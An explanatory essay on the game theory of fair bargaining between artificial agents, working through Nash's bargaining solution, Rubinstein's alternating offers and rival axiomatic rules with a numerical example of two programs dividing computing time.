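# Fairness in bargaining between artificial agents, and whether it can be formally solved

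## What would it mean to solve fairness in bargaining?

Two or more parties bargain when they could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. A buyer and a seller haggle over a price, two heirs over a house, two states over a border. Many deals would leave everyone better off than no deal, but each of them favours someone. Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem since the mid-twentieth century, mostly within game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Computer programs that act for themselves or for their owners face a sharper form of the problem, because they may have explicit numerical preferences, may be able to read each other's code, and can bind themselves in advance to a course of action.

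In July 2009, cousin_it took up this sharper form in "Fairness and Geometry", a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post asked how several programs that know each other's source code should play an asymmetric game, one in which the players' positions are not interchangeable. The programs first have to settle on an outcome that is "good and fair", and then something has to make each of them play its part. The post set enforcement aside, on the ground that programs with access to one another's code and a shared source of random numbers can hold each other to any joint plan. That left the choice of outcome, and the post ended by asking, "Can we solve fairness?"

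A later commenter replied that the problem had been solved in 1953, at least for two parties with perfect information. The commenter cited no paper, but the year and the phrase "threat point" match *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), in which the mathematician John Nash extended his earlier treatment of bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. The commenter was very likely a user called Perplexed, whom another participant credited elsewhere on the forum with bringing up that paper. Whether the commenter was right depends on what "solved" means, and on some other terms whose meanings are less familiar than they seem.

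### A bargaining problem in numbers

Suppose two programs, A and B, have to divide one unit of computing time on a shared machine. A gets a share x and B gets the remaining 1 − x. A's utility is x and B's is √(1 − x). If they fail to agree, the machine stands idle and both get a utility of 0.

A utility here is a number that represents an agent's preferences over gambles, not a measure of pleasure. Because B's utility is the square root of its share, B values additional time less the more it already has. A quarter of the unit gives B a utility of √0.25, or 0.5, which is halfway between the utility of nothing (0) and that of the whole unit (1). B is therefore indifferent between a guaranteed quarter and a coin toss for all or nothing. A, whose utility equals its share, would give up the same coin toss only for a guaranteed half or more.

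Since the numbers represent only preferences of this kind, their zero and their unit are arbitrary. If B's utilities are multiplied by 10 and increased by 3, getting nothing is worth 3 to B, the quarter is worth 8, and the whole unit is worth 13. The quarter is still halfway between the other two, and B chooses among gambles just as it did before. Squaring B's original utilities would change its choices, because the quarter would drop to 0.25 and B would then prefer the coin toss. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists two standard conditions on bargaining rules that reflect this: the solution must not depend on the origin of the utility scale, or on its units.

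Those conditions rule out giving both parties the same utility, even though that sounds fair. With the original numbers, A gets about 0.62 of the computing time under this rule. Multiplying B's utilities by 10 changes only the notation, yet it raises A's share to about 0.99. The conditions also rule out maximising total utility, because the same change reduces A's share from 0.75 to zero.

Every division of the time yields a pair of utilities. Plotted with A's utility along the bottom and B's up the side, these pairs form a curve, bowed outwards, from (0, 1), where B gets everything, to (1, 0), where A does. The programs can also agree on a lottery between outcomes, which gives each of them the average of its utilities from those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Lotteries among the divisions and the no-agreement outcome cover the region between the curve and the two axes. This region,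 including the curve, is the feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities the parties can reach together. The curve is its Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing. A coin toss between "all to A" and "all to B" gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the region, whereas an even split of the time gives (0.5, 0.71), which is as good for A and better for B.

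The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). A feasible set and a disagreement point together make up a bargaining problem. *Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) gives the example of two players dividing a piece of cake. If they can't agree on a division, each receives a predefined amount, although both could do better by agreeing. A solution, in the technical sense, is a rule that picks an outcome for every bargaining problem, so a good answer to a single dispute over computing time is not a solution.

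The comment uses the phrase "perfect information", but its claim about bargaining requires complete information, which means that everyone knows everyone's options and utilities. In game theory, perfect information concerns moves. *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications* (Etessami, 2026) defines a game of perfect information as one with a single node per information set, so a player whose turn it is always knows exactly what has happened so far. Chess has perfect information and poker does not. Bargainers can have one kind of information without the other. If A and B write down their demands at the same moment, knowing each other's utilities, they have complete information without perfect information. If they take turns making open offers but A doesn't know how much B values computing time, they see every move but lack complete information.

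Kuhn proved in 1953, as Etessami recounts, that every finite game of perfect information, in the strict sense, has an equilibrium in which no player needs to randomise and each player's plan remains a best reply to the others' from every point in the game onwards. Anyone who took the comment literally might arrive at this famous theorem, but it has no bearing on fairness.

### A rule that looked only at the frontier

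The 2009 post's own solution was to give each party a positive weight and choose the feasible point with the largest weighted sum of utilities. On the graph, this means sliding a straight line of fixed slope outwards until it just touches the frontier. The weights work as bargaining power, since more weight for A moves the touching point towards the outcomes that A prefers. Equal weights would not work, because doubling the scale of A's utility would also double A's influence. A party's weight therefore has to shrink as the scale of its utility grows, and the post suggested making the weight inversely proportional to the range of that party's gains across the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

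In the computing-time example, both agents' utilities range from 0 to 1, so the weights are equal and the rule maximises x + √(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.75. A gets three quarters of the time and B a quarter, with utilities of 0.75 and 0.5. Multiplying B's utilities by 10 increases B's range to 10 and reduces its weight to a tenth, so the division stays the same and the rule passes the test that the two simpler rules failed.

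The rule had other problems, some of which its author pointed out. It seemed natural, but there was no list of properties that only it satisfied. If B valued time exactly as A does, the frontier would be a straight line, the sliding line would touch all of it at once, and the rule would choose nothing. Another participant noticed that an almost straight frontier is hardly better. If it has an outward kink a thousandth of a unit high at the point where A gets nine tenths, the rule awards A nine tenths. If the kink is at the other end, A gets one tenth. No one would think such a small difference in the options justifies changing A's share that much. There was also the worry that a program able to rewrite its own utility function might do so to get a better deal.

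Wei Dai, another participant, raised the objection that ended the proposal. Dai's example was a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation) with an extra option for one player, but the computing-time example also shows the problem. Suppose that A could instead run its work on a machine elsewhere, which would be worth 0.8 to A and leave B with nothing. This outcome, (0.8, 0), lies below the frontier, because B could have about 0.45 while A has 0.8. Adding it therefore changes neither the frontier nor the ranges, and the rule still awards A 0.75. A rejects the deal because it can get 0.8 elsewhere.

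The same objection applies to any rule that depends only on the frontier. Any point the rule picks gives at least one party less than its maximum. If that party gains a private option worth slightly more to it than the deal and nothing to the other party, the frontier doesn't change, but the party no longer has a reason to accept the deal. The author conceded the point and abandoned this approach.

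Vartiainen (2007) reports a proof by Conley and colleagues that no social choice rule can satisfy the standard axioms of bargaining theory if it uses only the set of possible utilities, without a disagreement point (the outcome if bargaining fails). Vartiainen's solution is a rule that derives a reference point from the set of possible utilities and uses it in place of the disagreement point.

The commenter who cited 1953 replied that of course one cannot look at the frontier alone, since every presentation of the bargaining problem also includes a disagreement point, and Dai's extra option moves that point. This makes it a different problem, which may have a different answer. In the example, the disagreement point shifts from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0), leaving the last fifth of the computing time to bargain over.

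The reply is correct about the proposal's defect, but it skips a distinction some economists make between what a party gets while talks are stalled and what it gets by leaving for good. They treat an exit like A's as a minimum for A's share, not as the point from which to measure both parties' gains. On either view, a rule needs more information than the frontier provides. If the parties can also choose what to do after talks fail, the disagreement point depends on those choices, a problem Nash addressed in 1953 with his analysis of threats.

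### What "solved" could mean

Even when the problem is properly stated, someone who calls it solved could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In the most modest sense, solving fairness means proving that only one rule satisfies a short list of axioms. An axiom here is a condition that a reasonable rule ought to meet, such as giving the same outcome whatever units utility is measured in, or never choosing an outcome that both parties could improve on. Nash's theorem on two-party bargaining has this form. If the proof is correct, nobody can consistently accept all the axioms and reject the rule. But anyone who finds an axiom unreasonable can accept the proof and still use a different rule, and an axiom that suits one kind of negotiation may not suit another. INET's essay criticizes a standard economics textbook on similar grounds, because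 the textbook's list of axioms doesn't establish what makes the set-up of the problem valid or what its solution means.

The axioms alone do not establish the stronger claim that rational agents, each pursuing its own ends, would actually reach that outcome. Suppose that A and B submit their demands in secret. If the demands add up to no more than one unit, each program gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Say A demands 0.7 and B demands 0.3. Neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because it would get less time by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. Such a combination is called a Nash equilibrium. But 0.2 and 0.8 is also an equilibrium, as is every other pair that adds up to one. Both demanding the whole unit is an equilibrium too, since neither program gains by lowering its demand alone. All these equilibria exist even though both programs know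 each other's preferences completely.

A different procedure can narrow the possibilities, but the outcome then depends on which procedure is used. If A makes a single offer, in hundredths of the unit, which B can only accept or refuse, A can keep at least 0.99, because B prefers one hundredth to nothing. If B makes the offer instead, the advantage reverses. Each version has a clear prediction for rational players, but hardly anyone would call either result fair. The general difficulty, according to *Which decision theory should we use?*, another discussion on LessWrong, is that the choice among equilibria is often "indeterminate" and forces one to look outside the game, at the real situation that gave rise to it. The same discussion says that people on the forum knew how to build agents that share their gains "fairly" and punish defectors in only two cases, one of which was symmetric games.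 The asymmetric games in the 2009 post were hard because of this indeterminacy.

The most ambitious claim is that the chosen outcome is morally fair, meaning that it is the division the parties owe one another. This claim is hard to establish because of what the mathematics leaves out. Nash explained that his model keeps only the minimum information the solution requires. It represents the two individuals' attitudes towards the possible results as numbers and treats the actual courses of action as abstract objects. The solution therefore does not depend on who paid for the machine, or on whether B needs the time to keep a hospital's records in order, unless such facts affect the utilities or the disagreement point.

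Participants in the 2009 thread disagreed about whether this was acceptable. One wanted the fair outcome to depend on the scale of utility, arguing that a rule leaves out what fairness is about if it ignores that one person is getting far more out of a deal than another. Another argued that an agent looking for a partner in cooperation needs to know only how the partner will behave, and that preferences are enough for that. The first meant well-being by "utility" and the second meant a summary of choices, and they came close to agreeing that the exercise was not really about fairness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had already said this. He saw no outside standpoint from which an outcome is good and fair, only agents that each try to maximise their own utility and know that they reason alike.

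Another participant then asked how to measure and compare the well-being of self-modifying AIs. The critic who had insisted on well-being had no suggestion, and was not sure they would care about it even if someone found a way.

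## How does Nash's solution pick one division for two parties?

The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is its utility from the outcome minus its utility without an agreement. This doesn't require comparing one party's well-being with the other's. In the computing-time example, both parties get 0 if the machine stands idle, so the product is x times √(1 − x). An even split gives about 0.354, and three quarters for A gives 0.375. The maximum, about 0.385, comes when A gets two thirds of the time and B gets one third.

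Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that multiplying the two parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. According to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, he did this work as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, without knowing that game theory existed. The commenter on LessWrong probably had in mind Nash's 1953 paper, which added threats and a model of the negotiation itself.

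### The four conditions

A bargaining rule f takes the feasible set F and the disagreement point v = (vA, vB) and returns a pair of utilities, f(F, v) = (fA, fB).

Invariance requires that the real outcome not depend on the zero and unit of each party's utility, which are arbitrary. If A's utility uA becomes λA·uA + μA and B's utility uB becomes λB·uB + μB, where λA and λB are positive, then the rule's solution (fA, fB) must become (λA·fA + μA, λB·fB + μB). Equalizing utilities and maximizing total utility both fail this test.

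Pareto efficiency requires f(F, v) to lie on the Pareto frontier of F, so that neither party could get more without the other getting less. Nash based this on each party's wish to get as much as possible from the bargain.

Symmetry applies only when swapping the two parties would leave the numbers unchanged. If vA = vB, and F contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then fA = fB. Nash took this condition to express equal bargaining skill. It does not directly restrict the solution to an asymmetric problem like the one between A and B.

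Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the solution stay the same when only unchosen options are removed. If G is a subset of F, the disagreement point v stays the same, and f(F, v) lies in G, then f(G, v) = f(F, v). For example, if A and B would give A two thirds of the unit when every division is possible, they should still do so after learning that A's software can't use more than 0.8. Nash argued that parties who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to agree in advance not to try for certain other bargains. Such an agreement would reduce their options from F to G.

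Another defence of this last condition is that an arbitrator who always picks the outcome with the highest score on some measure of social gain will satisfy it automatically, because removing lower-scoring outcomes can't change which one scores highest (Narahari, 2012, *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*). Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, also find the condition natural where an explicit objective exists. But this defence supports the condition more for an arbitrator than for two bargaining parties, who have no common objective. The best-known rival to Nash's rule gives up this condition.

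Authors count the conditions differently. Narahari lists five because he adds the requirement that neither party get less than it would if they failed to agree. Nash numbered only three because his definition of utility already included invariance.

### The proof

Suppose a rule meets all four conditions, and F contains at least one point that both parties prefer to disagreement. Invariance lets us move the disagreement point to (0, 0). Among the points where neither party loses, exactly one maximizes the product uA·uB. Two different points can't tie for the maximum, because F includes lotteries, and a coin toss between the two would have a larger product than either.

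Dividing all of A's utilities by the amount A gets at this point, and all of B's by the amount B gets, moves the point to (1, 1). After this rescaling, no feasible point where both parties gain has a product of utilities above 1.

It follows that no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose some point (p, q) did. Consider a lottery that yields (p, q) with a small probability t and (1, 1) otherwise. Its utilities are 1 + t(p − 1) and 1 + t(q − 1), and their product is

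1 + t(p + q − 2) + t²(p − 1)(q − 1).

The middle term is positive. If t is small enough, the last term is too small to cancel it, so the product exceeds 1. That contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. So all of F lies on or below the line uA + uB = 2.

F fits inside a large enough square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the diagonal uA = uB. If this square were the feasible set, the rule would have to choose a point on the diagonal by symmetry, and the outermost such point, (1, 1), by efficiency. F is a subset of the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must also choose (1, 1) from F. Undoing the change of units gives the outcome with the largest product in the original problem.

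In the computing-time example, changing the units makes A's utility 1.5x and B's √(3(1 − x)). Their sum is 2 when x is two thirds, about 1.97 at an even split, and about 1.99 when A gets three quarters. The frontier therefore touches the line at one point and stays below it everywhere else.

The proof also has to show that at least one rule meets all the conditions, and the product rule does. A change of units multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. An outcome that is better for one party and no worse for the other has a larger product. In a symmetric problem, the mirror image of the best point would be equally good, and since there is only one best point, it must lie on the diagonal. If other outcomes are removed, the best point still has the largest product.

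The enclosing square makes the proof short and shows how much information the four conditions discard. Once the frontier touches the line at (1, 1), its shape further away cannot affect the result. For instance, it doesn't matter how much A could have got under the feasible deal most favourable to A.

### Why the more cautious party gets less

The value of x that maximises x√(1 − x) also maximises its square, x²(1 − x), which is easier to work with. The slope of the square is 2x − 3x², which is zero when x is two thirds. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) gives the general formula for utilities of this kind. If A's utility is its share to the power p and B's is its share to the power q, A gets p/(p + q) of the total. Here p is 1 and q is a half. If q were a quarter, B's gains from extra time would diminish even faster, and B would get only a fifth.

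A lower power means a greater dislike of gambles, which reduces B's share. At an even split, one more hundredth of the unit would raise A's utility from 0.50 to 0.51, so A would find it worth insisting on even at a risk of almost 2 percent that the talks collapse. B's utility would fall from about 0.707 to 0.700, so resisting is worth a risk of only about 1 percent to B. A can therefore push harder until it has two thirds, when another hundredth is worth a risk of about 1.5 percent to either of them. A small shift towards A increases the product of the gains exactly when A's percentage gain is larger than B's percentage loss, so the product peaks where the two are equal.

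*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) turns a similar idea into a game. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown. When the two players are in the same position, the only equilibrium is an even split of the gains. A more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap some of the nine small items they own between them. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The two utility scales are unrelated, so these numbers don't show that Bill gets the better deal, and doubling all of Jack's numbers would leave the swap unchanged. If Bill and Jack could also pay each other in money, and each valued money at a constant rate, they would make whichever swap created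 the most value and use a payment to equalize their profits.

### Would self-interested agents end up there?

The proof concerns rules, and A and B may not be following one. Nash described two separate ways of reaching the solution in the abstract of a 1950 RAND Corporation paper, which has the same title as the 1953 article. One uses axioms. The other models the negotiation, with each party choosing its own best course of action. In the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, Harsanyi quoted Nash's description of the task as "obtaining a suitable, and convincing, non-cooperative model for the negotiation". Game theorists call this task the Nash program.

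Once the disagreement point is settled, Nash's model is roughly the game of secret demands described earlier, in which every division on the frontier is an equilibrium. To choose among these equilibria, Nash blurred the edge of the feasible set, so that a pair of demands slightly beyond the frontier has some chance of succeeding.

Suppose the machine can certainly supply one unit of time and might supply up to 1.1. If A and B together ask for s units, and s lies between 1 and 1.1, the probability that both get their demands is 1 − ((s − 1)/0.1)². This falls slowly at first and then faster, reaching zero at 1.1. Each party must weigh a larger demand against a lower chance of getting anything. At the best demand, the percentage gain in utility from asking for slightly more equals the percentage fall in the chance of success. That fall depends only on the total, so it is the same for both parties.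 If A demands x and B demands y, A's percentage gain from a small increase is 1/x and B's is 1/(2y). These are equal only if A demands twice as much as B. Solving for the total gives demands of about 0.672 for A and 0.336 for B, with about a 0.5% chance of failure. As the range of uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach two thirds and one third.

The same reasoning works for other frontiers, as long as the chance of success depends only on how far the demands overshoot the frontier. The parties' percentage gains and losses then have to balance, which is also the condition for the largest product.

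Nash's argument works only if demands that total slightly more than 1 carry almost no risk of failure. Suppose instead that the chance of success falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the total rises from 1 to 1.1. At an even split, asking for another hundredth would increase A's utility from a deal by 2 percent but reduce the chance of success by 10 percentage points. A therefore keeps its demand unchanged, as does B, so the even split remains an equilibrium along with many others. Even when a slight excess carries almost no risk, some bad equilibria remain. If each party demands more than 1.1, neither can make a deal possible by lowering its demand alone.

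Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026), in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, use a related method for games in which some players may be unable to meet their constraints. They replace each player's constraint with a penalty for breaking it, find the equilibria, and follow them as the penalty grows without limit. The result can depend on the penalty function, and they point out a similar dependence in another concept for selecting equilibria. For the demand game, this means that slight uncertainty supports Nash's solution only if it is of the right kind and both parties see it the same way.

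### Taking turns

Ariel Rubinstein took a different approach in 1982, assuming that the parties lose by delaying agreement. Tyson recounts in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining* (2004) that Rubinstein asked how the division of a surplus would depend on the parties' impatience, and was surprised to find that a wide class of preferences led to a unique division, usually agreed at once.

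In the simplest version, A and B divide one unit, and for now each party's utility equals its share. A makes an offer, which B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes an offer after a delay, and they keep taking turns until someone accepts. A unit received one round later is worth dA to A and dB to B. These numbers, called discount factors, lie between 0 and 1, and a more patient party has a higher one.

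Let a be the share A keeps when A makes the offer, and let b be the share B keeps when B makes it. A has to leave B just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − a = dB·b. For the same reason, 1 − b = dA·a. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

a = (1 − dB)/(1 − dA·dB).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the party that makes the first offer keeps about 0.53. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A keeps about 0.71 when it makes the first offer and still gets about 0.64 when B does.

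This calculation assumed that each party always keeps the same share when it makes the offer. To drop that assumption, let M be the most that A can get in any equilibrium of the game that starts with A's offer. The strategies must also form an equilibrium at every later stage, so neither party can rely on threats it would not carry out. When B makes an offer, it never needs to give A more than dA·M, so it can be sure of at least 1 − dA·M. When A makes an offer, B will therefore refuse anything below dB(1 − dA·M). So M is at most 1 − dB(1 − dA·M), which rearranges to give the formula above as an upper limit. The same argument applied to the least that A can get gives the same number as a lower limit, so A's highest and lowest possible shares are equal.

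The advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks toward zero. If A discounts the future at a rate rA and B at a rate rB, A's share approaches rB/(rA + rB). Equally impatient parties split the unit evenly, which is also Nash's solution when each party's utility equals its share. If B is twice as impatient as A, A gets two thirds. Nash's solution can't reflect this difference because neither F nor v includes impatience. Matching the result requires giving the more patient party's gain extra weight in the product, which means giving up symmetry.

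When both parties are equally patient, the match with Nash's solution also holds for curved utilities. In the original example, B's utility is the square root of its share. If both parties discount utility by the same factor d, B accepts A's offer when √(1 − a) is at least d√b, and A accepts B's offer when 1 − b is at least d·a. Treating both conditions as equalities and solving them gives a = (1 + d)/(1 + d + d²). This is about 0.70 when d is 0.9, and it approaches Nash's two thirds as d approaches 1.

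A's utility from B's offer is d times its utility from its own offer, and B's utility from A's offer is d times its utility from its own. The two offers therefore have the same product of utilities, so they lie on opposite sides of the point where the product is largest, which is Nash's solution. As d approaches 1, the offers close in on that point from both sides. This holds whether d represents impatience or the chance that the talks survive a refusal, provided that both parties have the same d and an endless stalemate leaves both at the disagreement point.

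Tyson objects that turn-taking itself creates the bargaining power in such models. The party making an offer can force the other to choose between accepting it and losing part of the surplus, yet real negotiators are seldom barred from speaking out of turn, and a mediator would hardly reject a better offer because it came at the wrong moment. In a variant of the game, a random draw decides who makes each offer, and A is chosen two thirds of the time. If the parties are equally patient and their utilities equal their shares, A's expected share is also two thirds, however patient they both are. Rubinstein's model leads to Nash's solution partly because the turns alternate evenly, so the procedure builds in the symmetry that Nash assumed as an axiom.

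For programs that bargain through a fixed protocol, the turns may be perfectly real. But then whoever writes the protocol also influences the division.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. If A believed that B's utility was equal to B's share of the computing time, B would get half of the time under the product rule instead of a third, so B has a reason to hide its dislike of risk.

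The disagreement point also has to be fixed before the rule can be applied. In the 1950 paper, neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, so there is little to decide. In other situations there are several candidates. Narahari mentions the least each party can be held to when the other tries to hurt it, the outcome of some natural equilibrium without cooperation, and the result of threats the parties choose deliberately.

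A's outside machine, which was worth 0.8 to A and nothing to B, shows how much this choice can matter. If (0.8, 0) is the disagreement point, the rule maximises (x − 0.8)√(1 − x) and A gets about 0.93 of the time. If the outside machine is instead an exit that A can take between rounds of rapid alternating offers, A gets only about 0.8. B has to offer A as much as the exit is worth, but A can't get more by threatening to leave, because the threat wouldn't be credible.

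Agreements also have to be binding. Narahari's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −5 if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperating partner gets −1 and leaves the partner with −10. If the players can sign an enforceable contract and would otherwise get −5 each, the Nash solution gives them −2 each. Without enforcement, the only outcome they can sustain is −5 each, so they have nothing to bargain over.

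Finally, the feasible set has to be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this, but a program choosing from a finite menu of contracts may not be able to use them. Suppose A and B both have utilities equal to their shares, and the machine's scheduler offers only 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, or the reverse. Because the problem is symmetric, the symmetry condition requires equal utilities. The only feasible outcome with equal utilities is leaving the machine idle, which efficiency rules out, so no rule that returns a single outcome can satisfy both conditions. A lottery solves this, because a coin toss gives each party 0.5 on average. Nash allowed for this and remarked that a "fair bargain" might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

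Near ties are almost as awkward. If the second division gave B a utility of 0.601 instead of 0.6, the product rule would select it and A would get 0.4. A similar improvement to B's utility in the other division would make the rule select that one instead. If lotteries were allowed, the first change would reduce A's expected utility only from 0.5 to about 0.499.

Taking turns doesn't resolve the problem either. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. If A always insists on 0.6 and B expects this to continue, B does best to accept 0.4 immediately. A's refusal to accept 0.4 is credible, because 0.6 one round later is worth 0.54. The same reasoning works with the roles reversed, so both divisions are equilibria. Rubinstein's argument for a unique result relied on offers that leave the other party just indifferent between accepting and waiting, and the menu has none. Tyson's model, in which the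 parties can sign an agreement simultaneously at any of several moments before a deadline, has to exclude this kind of case. If two options remain at the deadline and both parties prefer either one to no agreement, the cost of delay doesn't determine which one they choose.

A rule can also return several outcomes at once, as in Nakada and Nakamura's version of the theory. Such a rule could treat A and B alike by returning both divisions of the computing time, but the two programs would still have to choose one.

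## Why accept Nash's axioms rather than others?

Only one rule satisfies all four of Nash's conditions, but other economists have replaced one of the four with a condition that sounds just as reasonable and got a different rule. In the computing-time example, Nash's rule gives A two thirds of the unit. Two well-known rivals give A 0.618 and 0.75, and a third gives a share that depends on the units of B's utility. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, cautions that different negotiations may call for different axioms.

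### More options, worse result

Suppose that A and B face a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The problem is symmetric, so Nash's rule gives each party 0.75. Then a better scheduler enlarges the set to one with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any amount A gets, B can now get at least as much as before. When A has 0.75, for example, B can have 0.775. But Nash's rule picks the point where the product of the gains is largest, which is now (1, 0.7), so B's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though its options have improved.

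Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that keeps efficiency, symmetry and invariance but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Under this condition, if the feasible set grows while the most that one party could get stays the same, the other party must not end up with less.

The only rule that meets these conditions gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If mA and mB are the most that A and B could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, the rule picks the point on the frontier where

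(uA − vA)/(mA − vA) = (uB − vB)/(mB − vB).

In the computing-time example, each party could gain at most 1, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x) and A gets 0.618. The rule gives B 0.75 in the first of the two sets above and about 0.769 in the second. Howard Raiffa had already described this rule in 1953, three years after Nash published his axioms and proof.

The proof resembles Nash's, but it puts a smaller symmetric set inside the feasible set, whereas Nash's put the feasible set inside a larger symmetric one. It first changes the units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each party's maximum is 1, which gives the rule's point the form (k, k). The smaller set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1), and symmetry and efficiency select (k, k) from it. The feasible set contains this smaller set and has the same maxima, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than k. Because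 (k, k) is on the frontier, neither can get more than k without the other getting less, so both get exactly k.

Defenders of Nash's rule can reply that the new scheduler changed more than B's options. In the smaller set, A could get the last quarter of its utility only by taking everything B had. In the larger set, moving from (0.769, 0.769) to (1, 0.7) raises A's utility by 30 percent and lowers B's by only 9 percent, so B has a weaker reason to refuse. On this view B's loss is not a paradox, but anyone who thinks both parties should share in an improvement will still find it hard to accept.

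### Equal gains

Individual monotonicity protects a party only when the other's maximum stays the same. A stronger condition requires that no expansion of the feasible set make either party worse off. According to Kıbrıs, Kalai showed in 1977 that only the egalitarian rule satisfies this condition together with symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and independence from where each utility scale has its zero. This rule gives both parties the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible.

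Like the rule of equal utilities discussed earlier, it is not invariant to the units of utility. On the original scales it gives A 0.618 of the computing time, the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, because both parties' maximum utilities happen to be 1. Doubling the scale of B's utility raises A's share to 0.828.

Only the egalitarian rule meets Kalai's conditions, and it depends on the units of utility, so no rule can combine those conditions with full invariance. Anyone who wants extra options never to hurt either party therefore has to say how one party's units of utility compare with the other's.

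Another argument for equal gains is that negotiating in stages doesn't change the result. Suppose A and B first divide half the machine's time, then use that agreement as the disagreement point when they bargain over the whole unit. Under Nash's rule, A ends up with about 0.61, instead of the 0.67 it would get by bargaining over the whole unit at once. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A gets about 0.58 instead of 0.62. The egalitarian rule gives A 0.618 either way, because if both parties gain equally at each stage, their total gains are also equal. Under the other two rules, the parties have a reason to argue over how the negotiation is staged.

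*Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) shows that a rule that satisfies a condition on sequences of bargaining problems and three other conditions must equalize gains on some pair of utility scales. The theorem doesn't determine which scales to use.

### The largest total

The relative utilitarian rule measures each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain, then maximizes the sum of the two fractions. This is close to the proposal in the 2009 LessWrong post, but it restores the disagreement point. In the computing-time example, it also gives A 0.75, whatever the units of B's utility.

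The case for this rule comes from agreements that the parties make before they know which problem they will face. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether A and B divide the computing time or a unit of storage, and each party's utility from storage is proportional to its share. Symmetry requires an even split of the storage. If the parties also plan to use Nash's rule for the computing time, they can both do better by agreeing in advance that A will get 0.75 of the time if they divide the time, and B will get 0.58 of the storage if they divide the storage. A's utility from the time rises by 0.083 and B's falls by 0.077. The extra 0.08 of storage is worth more to B than B loses on the time, and less to A than A gains, so both have higher expected utility before the toss.

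An exchange like this is possible whenever changing the division of the time would raise one party's rescaled utility by more than it lowers the other's, so none is possible only when the total rescaled utility is as large as it can be. A rule that is symmetric, ignores units and never leaves such an exchange unused must therefore maximize that total, apart from ties. The requirement to leave no exchange unused must be limited to pairs of problems in which each party's largest possible gain is the same in both, because the relative utilitarian rule violates it when those maxima differ.

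The rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also fails the monotonicity test because, like Nash's rule, it gives B 0.75 with the old scheduler and 0.7 with the new one.

Equal gains and the largest total gain usually require different outcomes, but Narahari proves that whenever both parties can gain, their utilities can be rescaled so that one outcome achieves both, and that this outcome is Nash's. In the computing-time example, this means multiplying B's utility by about 1.155. When A gets two thirds of the time, both parties then gain 0.667, and no other division gives a larger total. This is an attractive property of Nash's rule, but it is no independent reason to think that a unit of B's utility matters as much as 1.155 units of A's.

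### Which alternatives are irrelevant?

If A's software can use at most 0.8 of the computing time, Nash's rule still gives A two thirds, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule reduces A's share to 0.542 because A's maximum is lower. The relative utilitarian rule raises A's share from 0.75 to 0.8 because a smaller maximum makes each unit of A's utility count for more.

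| Rule | Condition it gives up | Condition it satisfies instead | A's share | A's share if B's utility is doubled | A's share if A can use at most 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | – | – | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Individual monotonicity | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.542 |
| Egalitarian | Invariance to units | Monotonicity for any growth of the set | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0.618 |
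| Relative utilitarian | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No wasted advance agreements | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, renames independence of irrelevant alternatives "contraction independence", because calling the lost alternatives irrelevant prejudges whether they are. Thomson adds that Nash himself expressed misgivings about the condition in 1953. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa objected that the lost alternatives may all have favoured the same party. When A loses every outcome above 0.8, B loses nothing of comparable value, so perhaps the agreement should move towards B. Later authors have tried to meet this objection by applying the condition only when the loss is balanced in some sense. One version applies only if each party's maximum payoff stays the same, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule satisfies it.

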